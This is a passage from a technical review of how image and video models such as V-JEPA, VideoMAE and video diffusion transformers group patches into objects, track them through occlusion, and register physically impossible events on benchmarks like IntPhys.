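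Li and colleagues' accuracy figures still hold, but their probe detects something closer to "nearby and probably continuous, or of the same class" than to "same object". This may be nearly as good as object identity for a small ball, but not for a bus or for two similar cars. When Singal compared objects of equal size, the probe grouped the patches of partly covered objects about as well as those of other objects.

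In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) found a mechanism that could produce such short-range links. They trained the quadratic probe on pictures of two identical blobs, then tested it on copies with the patches rotated or rearranged within each blob. The probe did better on the intact blobs but stayed far above chance on the scrambled ones. Certain attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when an outline continues into it. Disabling the five most sensitive heads generally hurt the probe more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, and often did so more selectively than disabling random heads. These links join only neighbouring patches, so later layers would have to pass them on to connect the far ends of an object.

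The weak result for pixel reconstruction is less settled. Singal's probe reached an AUROC of only 0.54 on MAE, but it used a single layer, and Li and colleagues found that MAE's best layer was very early in the network. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, tested same-class pairs from ADE20K and measured 0.836 for a smaller MAE trained on COCO, against 0.833 for DINOv2 and 0.871 for DINOv3. The nearness of patches to each other could account for much of all three scores, but the result still makes it hard to claim that learning to reconstruct pixels prevents an encoder from grouping patches by object.

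### Matching patches across frames

Video adds a second grouping problem, because the patches that cover a ball in one frame may cover only grass in the next. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024), an early study of video transformers, used no probe. For each attention head, it divided videos into regions of space and time with similar features, then clustered the regions across videos into "concepts". In four models trained in different ways, early layers mostly divided the video by position, while middle layers contained concepts that followed individual objects. Some concepts in later layers responded to events, such as an object dropping into a container.

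One of the four, TCOW, was trained on labelled videos to follow objects through occlusion. Its best concepts overlapped with the true containers by 73.8%, nearly as much as the model's final output (78.2%). For the target object, the overlap was 19.2%, compared with 36.8% for the output. The visible container was therefore much easier to find inside the model than the object it might be hiding. A VideoMAE trained only to reconstruct pixels had concepts that overlapped with the main object in real videos by 45.0% at best, about the same as the other models not trained to outline objects. This is further evidence that pixel reconstruction can produce object-like groups, although separating one prominent object from its background is easier than separating two zebras.

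Later work looks directly at attention. Attention compares a patch's query with the keys of other patches, and the match determines how much of each patch's value it passes on. In image encoders, *Objects as Addresses* finds that queries and keys better preserve which individual a patch belongs to, while values better preserve its category. In a video generator, the same comparison can link patches in different frames. Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, call their method DiffTrack. For patch i in the first frame and patch j in a later one, they calculate

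C(i, j) = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

and take the j with the highest value as the new position of i. They tested the generator CogVideoX-2B on its own videos, using a separate tracking program to find the correct positions of visible points. The 20 best combinations of layer and denoising step all came from one of the 30 layers. Matching improved as the noise cleared, then declined slightly near the end. Other layers were confident but wrong, matching each point to its old position even after the object had moved.

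Nam and colleagues also tested whether these links affect the videos. They degraded the model's prediction by switching off attention between frames in three of the best layers, then steered generation away from the degraded version. Human raters preferred the resulting motion in 85% of comparisons for CogVideoX-2B and 59% for the larger CogVideoX-5B.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When and What to Match in Diffusion-Based Point Tracking*, found a division of labour among single heads in Wan2.1. They picked points that had moved at least 64 pixels and recorded where three heads found the best match:

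| Head | Within 16 pixels of the point's new position | Share of the object's patches that respond strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the point | 88.0% | 18.9% |
| Follows the object | 58.4% | 68.6% |
| Stays at the old position | not reported | 0.6% |

The last head's best match was within 16 pixels of the old position every time. Averaging over a layer mixes these signals, and in every layer of the two generators tested, at least one head tracked points better than the whole layer. The compressed video also lags slightly behind the frames it represents, and reading Wan2.1's features 1.2 frames later raised accuracy by 10 points. A failure to find a match may therefore come from looking at the wrong head or the wrong moment. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) describes how these differences between heads could arise. Over nine training runs, a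 minority of heads became much more focused while the average stayed flat or fell.

Good matching still isn't object permanence. Son, An and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Leveraging Video Diffusion Transformer Features for Robust Point Tracking*, compared many models by matching each later frame directly to the first. An object that comes back into view can then be found by its appearance, even if the model kept no state for it in the meantime, much as a language model can look up a box's contents only when asked. The table gives the average share of points located correctly, at tolerances from 1 to 16 pixels, in videos sorted by how often points vanish and return:

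| Model | Never | Occasionally | Frequently |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B | 47.5% | 36.0% | 25.0% |
| Wan2.1-14B | 41.7% | 32.3% | 23.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 31.4% | 26.3% | 18.8% |
| DINOv3-7B | 28.0% | 26.7% | 23.6% |

DINOv3 processes each frame alone, so it can't carry anything over from earlier frames. CogVideoX-5B scores nearly 20 points higher than DINOv3 on videos where points stay in view, but only 1.4 higher on videos where they often disappear. If the generators' advantage came from remembering hidden objects, one would expect a larger lead when points often disappear, though the videos may also differ in other ways, such as speed of movement.

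Appearance also fails when two objects look alike or when one object changes how it looks. In *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a video generator's features to outline two identical moving balls. The outlines had 87.2% overlap with the correct ones, while most other methods stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The features worked best when the input was almost all noise and showed little but coarse movement. *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* uses movement to define objects. It generates several possible futures for a scene and groups regions that move together. A mug and its handle would move together in every future, even if their patches are far apart, while the mug and the table would not.

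### Slot models

Slot models build the grouping into the network by giving each object its own vector, called a slot. The best-known design is Slot Attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). With slots sₖ and patch activations hᵢ, each round computes

aᵢₖ = softmaxₖ((W_Q sₖ) · (W_K hᵢ) / √d)

uₖ = Σᵢ aᵢₖ W_V hᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢₖ

The softmax runs over the slots, so they compete for each patch, and a patch that goes 90% to one slot has only 10% left for the rest. The second line averages the patches assigned to each slot. A small recurrent network then updates the slot from its old value and uₖ, and the process repeats a few times. For video, the slots in each frame start from their values in the previous frame, so a slot could keep an object's state while the object is out of view.

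Slots work well on simple artificial scenes. Geusen and Konukoglu note that nobody has managed to learn the grouping and the features together from scratch on natural images, and that successful slot models rely on an encoder already trained on millions of images. Training with slots also does not necessarily help to separate similar objects. FT-DINOSAUR, which adapts such an encoder for slots, produced patch features that clustered into objects better than DINOv2's (0.366 against 0.273 on a standard index), but its AUROC on same-class pairs was lower, at 0.724 against DINOv2's 0.833.

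The formula also shows how a slot can lose a hidden object. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and its slot now gets only 1% of each remaining patch. Dividing by the small total scales these shares up to a full average, so uₖ describes the screen and background as strongly as it used to describe the ball. Unless the recurrent network has learned to ignore this input, it overwrites the slot's information about the ball, and a different slot may represent the ball when it reappears.

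Two identical balls can also swap slots. Suppose they roll behind a screen from opposite sides and cross. If each slot has kept only its ball's appearance and last position, the left slot will be matched to the ball that comes out on the left, which is the one that went in on the right. A count of the objects would still be correct, but each slot would hold the wrong ball. To avoid the swap, a slot has to keep estimating its ball's position from its earlier motion while the ball is hidden.

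## Reactions to physically impossible events

A model might store the state of a hidden ball in a slot, in ordinary patch activations, or in some form no probe has detected. Violation-of-expectation tests measure only the model's surprise, so researchers can use them without knowing how the state is stored.

### What a matched set shows

IntPhys, the benchmark by Riochet and colleagues, covers three rules: object permanence, shape constancy (a cube doesn't turn into a cone) and continuity (an object doesn't jump from one place to another). The violation happens in plain view in half of the scenarios and behind a screen in the other half. In the hardest scenarios, a second violation reverses the first. For example, an object vanishes and later returns, so the beginning and end of the clip are consistent with each other.

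In the matched sets of four clips, any stretch of video entirely before or after the change appears in one possible and one impossible clip, so it adds the same surprise to both. Only a stretch with frames from both before and after the change can distinguish the possible clips from the impossible ones.

A high score therefore shows that the model relates the objects that went behind the screen to those that come out, but not that it estimated where they were while they were hidden. Half of the changes happen in plain view, so a higher IntPhys score doesn't necessarily mean better object permanence.

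Two other benchmarks test more rules. *GRASP* (2023) uses simulated scenes to test rules including gravity, support and collisions. Some of its events could break either of two rules. For example, a ball that ends up beyond a barrier may have jumped there or rolled through it. InfLevel-lab has about 4,000 filmed clips testing permanence, gravity and solidity, the rule that objects can't pass through each other. For gravity and solidity, a separate clip first shows something the viewer has to remember, such as whether a cup has a bottom.

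### How V-JEPA compares

Garrido and colleagues measured V-JEPA's surprise on all three benchmarks without any further training. The largest version identified the impossible clip in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab, with chance at 50%. For a breakdown by rule, they trained five smaller V-JEPA models on instructional videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks. These are the rules on which V-JEPA did significantly better:

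| Benchmark | Rule | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

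V-JEPA showed no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or for gravity or solidity in InfLevel-lab. The InfLevel-lab failures are weak evidence about its understanding of physics, because its input is too short to include the clip that shows the cup. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did that of untrained networks. The clips in each relabelled pair were no longer equally hard, because in the impossible one an object might fall through the cup and bounce on the table.

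Three other models did only slightly better than untrained networks: VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and the language-based Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues asked the two language-based models which clip of a pair was impossible. Gemini declined to choose in 10 to 15% of cases, which counted as errors. Qwen gave each clip a probability of around 0.5, so its low score wasn't just a problem with wording the answer.

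### Surprise within a two-second window

On the larger private test set of IntPhys, V-JEPA's average surprise picked the wrong clip in fewer than 1% of pairs, even when the change was hidden. Judging single clips is harder. The table gives the error rates for V-JEPA's maximum surprise and for people, with chance at 50%:

| Rule | V-JEPA, visible change | V-JEPA, hidden change | People, visible change | People, hidden change |
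|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 8.0% | 28.1% | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| Shape constancy | 11.9% | 29.7% | 22.0% | 30.0% |
| Continuity | 7.8% | 43.9% | 28.0% | 47.0% |

V-JEPA is clearly better than people at spotting physically impossible events when the change is visible and about equal when it is hidden. Both perform close to chance when an object jumps behind a screen.

These results cover only a short time. On IntPhys, V-JEPA's window was 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second, or 2.1 seconds, and the model carries nothing over from one window to the next. Within a window, it doesn't need to keep a state for the hidden object, because it can directly use the frames from before the screen rose.

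The surprise may not even require an input in which the object is hidden. When Garrido and colleagues used one context length for every rule and benchmark, V-JEPA still did well with two frames of context, from which it predicted the next 14. If a ball is visible in those two frames, V-JEPA only has to predict that there will still be a ball a second or two later. Garrido and colleagues suggest that this is easier than remembering an object that appeared early in a long context and then disappeared. In that case, the surprise is evidence that V-JEPA expects visible objects to last, which is a weaker ability than keeping track of hidden ones.

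### What the training has to include

Garrido and colleagues also varied V-JEPA's training. Replacing the large masked blocks with randomly chosen tubelets lowered scores by about 20 points on ordinary video classification but by only about 5 on IntPhys. Masking the end of every clip, which is closer to predicting the future, seemed to make the IntPhys results slightly worse. A small model with 115 million parameters still scored over 85%.

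The choice of videos mattered more. Models trained only on Something-Something v2, a set of clips of people handling objects, scored almost at chance, while models trained on instructional videos did best. The amount of video can't fully explain this difference, because a random 128 hours of instructional videos was enough to score above 70% on every rule, and Something-Something v2 contains roughly 200 hours. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a model can learn these regularities from ordinary video without built-in knowledge of objects. That conclusion looks sound for the rules in IntPhys, since nothing in V-JEPA's design refers to objects.

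### Longer occlusions in IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder with 1,416 clips that are more realistic and last about ten seconds each. Objects stay hidden for longer, and in some clips the camera turns away and back. The clips test four rules: permanence, immutability (an object keeps its shape and structure), continuity and solidity. In one solidity scene, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. In the possible clips, the ball changes course if the brick is there and rolls straight on if it isn't. The impossible clips swap these outcomes.

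| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |

People scored 96.4% on IntPhys 2. The models' scores were low, and even these overstate their performance because each is the best result from several settings, often about a dozen.

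The IntPhys scores also complicate the comparison between predicting pixels and predicting activations. Cosmos does nearly as well as V-JEPA 2, though Bordes and colleagues count it as a pixel predictor because it predicts compressed video encoded for reconstructing the picture. Unlike VideoMAEv2, Cosmos was trained to predict future frames, so VideoMAEv2's low score may come partly from using it for a task it wasn't trained on, and not just from its pixel target.

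Bordes and colleagues suggest that the longer occlusions are one reason for the drop on IntPhys 2. The moving camera is a less likely cause, since the models were also close to chance with a fixed camera. V-JEPA did best on permanence, scoring 63% with fixed cameras and 68% with moving ones, but these subsets are small and the scores are again the best of several.

Some scenes exist in three versions that differ only in incidental details such as drifting clouds, and these details could change the answers of language-based models. They may also affect measurements of surprise, because surprise differs so little between possible and impossible clips, even on IntPhys.

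### Where impossible events become readable

Surprise depends on both the encoder and the predictor. To study the encoder alone, Joseph and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of every layer to label IntPhys clips as possible or impossible. They tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and several of VideoMAEv2. In all three V-JEPA 2 encoders, accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and rose steeply to between 85 and 95% about a third of the way through the network. The researchers call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the layers and then declined towards the output.

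Violations of permanence, shape constancy and continuity became decodable at about the same depth in the network. The largest VideoMAEv2 encoder showed a similar rise, although its surprise score on the same benchmark is only 59%. Its activations thus contain information about impossible events that is barely reflected in its pixel predictions. The smaller VideoMAEv2 encoders showed no reliable rise.

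Joseph and colleagues ran the same probes on other tasks to check whether the rise was a general effect of depth. They found no jump at this depth for counting objects, classifying still images or naming the action in a clip, but they did find one for separating shuffled from unshuffled videos. The probes may therefore be detecting something broader than physics at this depth, such as whether successive frames fit together.

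The decline towards the output also affects prediction. Joseph and colleagues trained new predictors on different layers of V-JEPA 2, and surprise best separated possible from impossible clips when the predictor used layers from the middle third. However, a predictor trained on the first layer also did well, even though linear probes were at chance there, because it could learn the missing steps itself.

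*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) seems to contradict the late rise. In a small VideoMAE, a linear probe reached 70% accuracy on IntPhys, and it was already that accurate in the first layer. But whenever a probe scored below 50% on the validation clips, Alam reversed its answers and reported the reversed accuracy. A probe that has memorised one clip will tend to give the same answer for its near-identical partner, which has the opposite label, and reversing the answers makes these wrong answers count as correct. Joseph and colleagues used grouped cross-validation, which keeps related clips together in either the training or the test data.

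Alam also added the probe's direction to the activations, which changed the probe's output. This was bound to happen because the output is a weighted sum of the activations, with that direction as the weights, so it isn't evidence that VideoMAE's own predictions would change.

### Speed before direction

To find out what the encoder computes at this depth, Joseph and colleagues made 392 clips of a single ball filmed from above, covering eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting points. Speed was readable from the early layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2. Speed may need less processing because a faster ball changes more of the picture whichever way it moves.

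Between layers 7 and 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, which has 24 layers, the ball's direction suddenly became readable from single patches all over the frame. Earlier layers also carry signs of direction, but these depend on where the ball is. A probe trained on one half of the frame worked on the other half only from about layer 8. The jump therefore seems to mark where information about direction spreads across the frame, not where it first arises.

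*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* supports this. Its probe on the same encoder only had to classify direction into eight categories, which it did with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. The depth at which direction "emerges" therefore depends on the form and precision required of the probe's output.

### A ring of directions

Within each layer, Joseph and colleagues described how single units of the network respond to direction with the formula

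y = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

where y is the unit's activation, θ is the ball's direction and the three β values are specific to the unit. This curve has one peak, which is the unit's preferred direction. At layer 8, the preferred directions of different units cover the whole circle. In the first layer, the responses to direction are scattered and disorganised.

If four units prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the ball moves at 30°, their activations relative to their averages are 0.87, 0.50, −0.87 and −0.50. No single unit encodes the angle, but two weighted sums of the four recover its cosine and sine. Joseph and colleagues compare this with how groups of neurons represent motion in primate brains. The ring shape alone isn't very informative, because directions repeat after 360°, so any code that places similar directions close together will form a loop. Joseph and colleagues found no ring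 for speed, which doesn't repeat.

The code is also highly redundant, which explains why steering along one probe direction failed. As a simplified example, suppose a probe averages 20 equally strong copies of the ball's direction, all pointing to 0°. Turning one copy to 90° moves the average by only 3°, turning ten moves it by 45°, and turning 19 moves it by 87°.

Joseph and colleagues tested steering with a probe trained on different clips from the ones they had used to find the steering directions. Before steering, this probe's reading was 83° from the target on average. Steering with up to five probes left an error of more than 50°, while steering with 20 reduced it to 12°. This shows that steering also changes the reading of a probe that wasn't used to design it. But the test measured only a probe's reading, so it is still unknown whether V-JEPA 2's predictor would move the ball in the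 new direction.

### Is this a physics engine?

A physics engine keeps a few numbers for each object, such as its position and velocity, and uses them for every calculation. Joseph and colleagues conclude that video encoders instead use representations that are spread over many dimensions and specific to each task. There is good evidence that the representations are spread over many dimensions, but weaker evidence that they are specific to each task.

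An angle copied across 20 dimensions is still one variable, so the number of dimensions doesn't determine the number of variables. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* also finds direction spread across 57% of the dimensions, yet describes it as a single variable with a causal role. Removing the directions it had identified at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random ones.

The failure of steering with a single probe is also ambiguous. Emneby and colleagues found that steering language models with ordinary linear probes had almost no effect until a penalty on large weights changed the direction the probes identified.

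Another argument is that the probes could read velocity and acceleration at the same depth, whereas an engine that calculated acceleration from changes in velocity would need velocity first. But every ball in the acceleration clips started from rest and accelerated steadily for 0.67 seconds. Its average speed was therefore always 0.33 times its acceleration, so a probe could read the acceleration from the speed alone.

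To test whether the encoder reuses direction to judge what is possible, Joseph and colleagues measured how far the two sets of probe directions overlap:

overlap = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / k_B

Here the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two sets, and the bars denote the sum of the squared entries inside them. k_A and k_B are the numbers of directions in the first and second sets, and d is the length of an activation. Two unrelated sets would overlap by about k_A/d. At layer 8, the direction probes spanned 136 of 1,024 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance was 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%.

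Joseph and colleagues take this to rule out reuse, but a calculation can store its result separately from its inputs. For example, a program that multiplies speed by time can store the distance in a different variable from the speed.

Their attention experiment is a better test because it changes the calculation itself. In the layers of the emergence zone, they blocked attention between tubelets within a certain distance in space, in time or both:

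| Blocked attention | Direction (R²) | IntPhys | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Both, up to 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Both, up to 5 patches and 2 time steps | below 0 | 60.3% | 31.8% |

Still-image classification (ImageNet) changes little, and Joseph and colleagues conclude that the same local attention supports both direction and the detection of impossible events.

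The rows also show that the readability of direction and IntPhys accuracy do not always fall together. Blocking three time steps leaves direction fairly readable but reduces IntPhys accuracy almost to chance. With both kinds of blocking, direction becomes nearly or completely unreadable, while IntPhys accuracy stays at 60% or more. A model can therefore recognise some impossible clips even when direction is not readable.

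Even so, IntPhys isn't well suited to testing whether the encoder reuses direction information to recognise impossible events. A physics engine could register that a cube had become a cone, or that a stationary ball had vanished, without using the object's direction. Clips in which a ball comes out from behind a screen moving the wrong way would be a fairer test. If removing the direction information made these clips harder to recognise as impossible but didn't affect recognition of shape changes, that would be evidence that the encoder reuses direction.

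### Why the probing studies disagree

Later probing studies reached different conclusions about harder clips. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could read information about intuitive physics from V-JEPA, VideoMAE and the video generator LTX-Video. But *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues) found that probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2 stayed near chance on intuitive physics. The same kinds of probe detected camera movement with an AUROC above 0.90, so the method worked.

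Punzo and colleagues used the main part of IntPhys 2 and a second benchmark, Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). They counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both possible clips scored higher than both impossible ones. Four of the 24 possible rankings satisfy this, so chance is 17%. In MVP, both clips of a pair had to be right, which would happen 25% of the time with independent guesses. These are the results at each model's best layer:

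| Model | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

The ranking of the models on IntPhys 2 is unreliable, because the test set has only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score with the attentive probe had a standard deviation of 12 points over three runs. LTX-Video scored lowest with that probe on both benchmarks, though *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) argues that diffusion models contain more physical knowledge than their videos show.

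On IntPhys 2, V-JEPA's surprise identified the impossible clip in only 54% of pairs. On the same benchmark, Punzo and colleagues' attentive probe met a stricter standard, ranking all four clips correctly, in 65% of scenes. The main difference between the studies is that surprise relies on V-JEPA's own predictor and no examples of impossible events, while the probe was trained on 604 labelled clips.

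The attentive probe can also compare what is visible before and after an occlusion, so some of its accuracy may come from the probe rather than the encoder. When Punzo and colleagues trained it on shuffled labels, its scores fell to roughly chance, but this control detects memorisation, not that kind of comparison. The linear probes, which also scored well above chance, are better evidence about the encoders.

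But the probes may be detecting something other than an expectation about hidden objects. Replacing each clip with a single repeated frame reduced the attentive probe's score on V-JEPA from 67% to 16%, in the one run used for this check, so the probe needs more than one frame. Shuffling the frames reduced the score to 39% for V-JEPA but left it at 61% for V-JEPA 2.1. In the scene with the brick, for example, frame order isn't needed, because a few frames show whether there is a brick on the path and whether the ball went straight on, and these two facts determine whether the event is possible.

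Limited scene variety is another likely source of the high scores on MVP. Punzo and colleagues kept 4,943 pairs, 55% from InfLevel-lab and 41% from GRASP, and Garrido and colleagues list both benchmarks as lacking varied scenes. No pair was in both the training and test sets, but a probe could learn what a violation looks like in one set-up and recognise it when the same set-up appears again. This might explain part of the gap between the 95% on MVP and the 62 to 66% that V-JEPA's surprise scored on the two source benchmarks.

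The choice of clips is a plausible reason for the near-chance results of Musa and colleagues, since Joseph and colleagues detected impossible events with 85 to 95% accuracy on IntPhys using the same kinds of encoder. The type of probe probably matters too. Musa and colleagues call theirs lightweight, and for most encoders in the table, the linear probe scored far lower than the attentive one.

Differences in scoring may also contribute. AUROC, which Musa and colleagues use for their other tasks, compares clips from different scenes, while Punzo and colleagues rank clips within a scene. A probe that always scores the impossible clips in a scene 0.2 higher than the possible ones would rank the clips in every scene correctly. But if its scores also varied between scenes with a standard deviation of 1, its AUROC would be only about 0.56. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Punzo and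 colleagues' attentive probes also labelled 73 to 83% of single clips correctly for the V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders. Researchers could separate these causes by training both kinds of probe on some scene types from IntPhys 2, testing them on others and reporting both scores.

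## What a video predictor keeps of a hidden object

Surprise is a single number for a stretch of video, so it doesn't show what a predictor expected at the spot where an object disappeared from view. Xie and Alanwar ran into this problem when they compared V-JEPA 2's prediction error with viewers' ratings on three sets of filmed magic tricks. The error followed the amount of movement in the picture, never the moments that people found surprising. Either the model had no expectation to violate, or its prediction error didn't reveal one, so they built a test that examines the predictor's output for the hidden region.

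### Two worlds that differ in one place

Each scene is a computer-generated clip at 7.5 frames per second in which a ball rolls along a row at constant speed, with up to four rectangles moving above it. At one frame the clip splits into two versions, or worlds, one in which the ball keeps rolling and one in which it vanishes. The two worlds differ only after the split, and only in the pixels of the band along which the ball rolls.

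The encoder receives 32 frames, starting four frames before the split, but without the tubelets that cover the band from the split onward. It gets about half a second of the ball, followed by everything except the place where the ball should be. The predictor then infers activations for the missing tubelets:

ẑ = P(E(x_visible))

Next, the same encoder processes each world in full, which gives two sets of reference activations for the missing region, z_present and z_absent. The prediction counts as "present" if it is closer to z_present than to z_absent, measured by average absolute difference. Xie and Alanwar repeat this comparison for each 0.27-second tubelet along the time axis, using only a small box around the ball's expected position. There are 60 scenes (four ball sizes, three numbers of rectangles and five random variations), so a result near 50% is uncertain by about 13 percentage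 points.

The test hides the ball by withholding part of the picture from the encoder, as in V-JEPA 2's training. If the ball rolls on, the correct activations for the missing tubelets are those of a ball, so the training objective rewards the behaviour being tested. If a screen were painted over the ball instead, the correct activations would be those of the screen.

In a second version, the ball stands still. In a third, an opaque box closes over the ball, stays put or moves along the row, and opens after 0.53 to 2.93 seconds. The comparison in this third version takes place when the box opens.

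A predictor's output might be closer to the world with a ball even if the predictor has no memory. The never-shown control measures this bias with scenes that never contain a ball, or with a box that never held one. In the exit control, a ball leaves the frame just as the hiding begins, which distinguishes memory of a ball at this spot from memory of a ball somewhere in the clip. For comparison, Xie and Alanwar score a copy of the encoder's activations from the last moment before the hiding, which is what a model that repeated its last view would produce.

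### Moving, stationary and boxed balls

They tested three sizes of the released V-JEPA 2, called Large, Huge and giant. The table gives the share of scenes in which the prediction was closer to the world with the ball, by the time since the ball was last visible:

| Ball and model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 0.80 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, Large | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Moving, Huge | 92% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 3% |
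| Moving, giant | 98% | 17% | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| Moving, never shown (Huge) | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Stationary, Large | 95% | 25% | 23% | 8% | 12% |
| Stationary, Huge | 100% | 83% | 63% | 42% | 52% |
| Stationary, giant | 100% | 12% | 27% | 10% | 3% |
| Stationary, never shown (Huge) | 67% | 23% | 7% | 2% | 0% |

All three models lose the moving ball after a single step. Difficulty in predicting the ball's new position is unlikely to explain this, because the ball rolls only 6.4 pixels in 0.27 seconds, less than half the width of a patch. In 15 of the 60 scenes the ball is 64 pixels wide, so after one step it still overlaps its previous position by about nine tenths of its width. The Huge model's prediction was closer to the empty world in all 15 scenes.

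The models also don't predict that the ball stays where it was last seen. Xie and Alanwar added a third world in which the ball stops at that point. From 0.8 seconds on, the Huge model's prediction was still closest to the world without a ball in 60 to 97% of cases.

All three models keep a stationary ball in their predictions more often, Huge by far the most. From 0.53 seconds to the end of the clip, Huge's prediction was closer to the world with the ball in 41% of scenes on average, compared with 16% for Large and 13% for giant. In controls where the ball was never shown, the figure stayed at 7% or below. Copying the last view would have scored 97 to 98%.

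Boxes are the hardest case. When a moving box opened after 0.53 seconds, the Huge model's prediction contained the ball, by this measure, in 5% of scenes, and in none when the box opened after two seconds. Results were little better for a box that stayed in place, at 3 to 17%. Yet the same model identified the impossible clip in 84% of IntPhys pairs when Xie and Alanwar gave it two frames of context, so a model can score well on that benchmark without keeping a hidden ball in this sense.

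Raising the frame rate changes little. At 15 and 30 frames per second, the Huge model's prediction stays on the side of the ball until 0.27 seconds after the ball was last visible. The other two models lose the ball after one or two steps, even though the steps are shorter.

### Decision against trace

These percentages come from a choice between two options, so they don't show how close the choice was. Xie and Alanwar therefore also calculate a signed distance,

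e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

which is +1 if the prediction matches the world with the ball, −1 if it matches the empty one and 0 if it is equally far from both. For the Huge model and a moving ball, e was +0.014 at the first step and −0.030 at the second. A change of 0.044, on a scale with a range of 2, was enough to turn 92% into 0%. In the never-shown control e was −0.094 at the second step, and this gap between the two conditions lasted until the end of the clip. The prediction therefore still depends on whether there was a ball.

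The signed distance understates how much remains, because errors of other kinds push it towards zero. Suppose the activations for the empty world are (0, 0) and those for the world with the ball are (1, 1). A prediction of (3, −1) is at a distance of 4 from both, so e is 0. But its two numbers average 1, just like those of the world with the ball. A projection onto the axis between the worlds picks this up:

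α = ((ẑ − z_absent) · (z_present − z_absent)) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

Here each z is an average over the region, and the bars stand for ordinary length. The value of α is 1 for the world with the ball and 0 for the empty world. The prediction (3, −1) gives α = (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the same value as the world with the ball.

At 0.53 seconds after the moving ball was last visible, α was 0.43 for the Huge model's prediction, 0.14 for the never-shown control and 0.87 for the copy of the last view. The prediction was 0.29 above the control and the copy was 0.73 above it, so the prediction kept about 40% of the trace in the copy. At the same moment, the decision was "absent" in 82% of scenes. After 2.93 seconds, α was still 0.33 for the prediction, against 0.13 for the control. The exit control never rose above 0.19, so the trace depends on a ball being at this position, not just on a ball having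 been in the clip.

The same calculation for every kind of scene, at several delays, gives these ranges:

| Trace as a share of the copy's | Large | Huge | giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 19–36% | 40–50% | 36–59% |
| Stationary ball | 31–37% | 37–60% | 24–34% |
| Ball in a box | 30–37% | 14–41% | 21–45% |

In the Huge model, the trace of a boxed ball shrank from 41% after half a second to 14% after 2.93 seconds.

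Nothing supports reading an α of 0.43 as a 43% belief in the ball. An ideal predictor trained on absolute error would predict the more likely outcome in full, so its α would drop straight from 1 to 0 when its belief fell below one half. Real predictions lie in between, which may be due as much to imprecise activations as to uncertainty. Xie and Alanwar say that calibrating their measures would require a predictor with a known belief, and they haven't tested one.

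They lead with the decision because anyone using the predictor's output would get that decision. This is sensible if the user has to pick the closer of two outcomes. But a second network trained on the output might still use a weak trace, so "lost within 0.3 seconds" applies only to the decision, not to the information.

### Filling in from the surroundings

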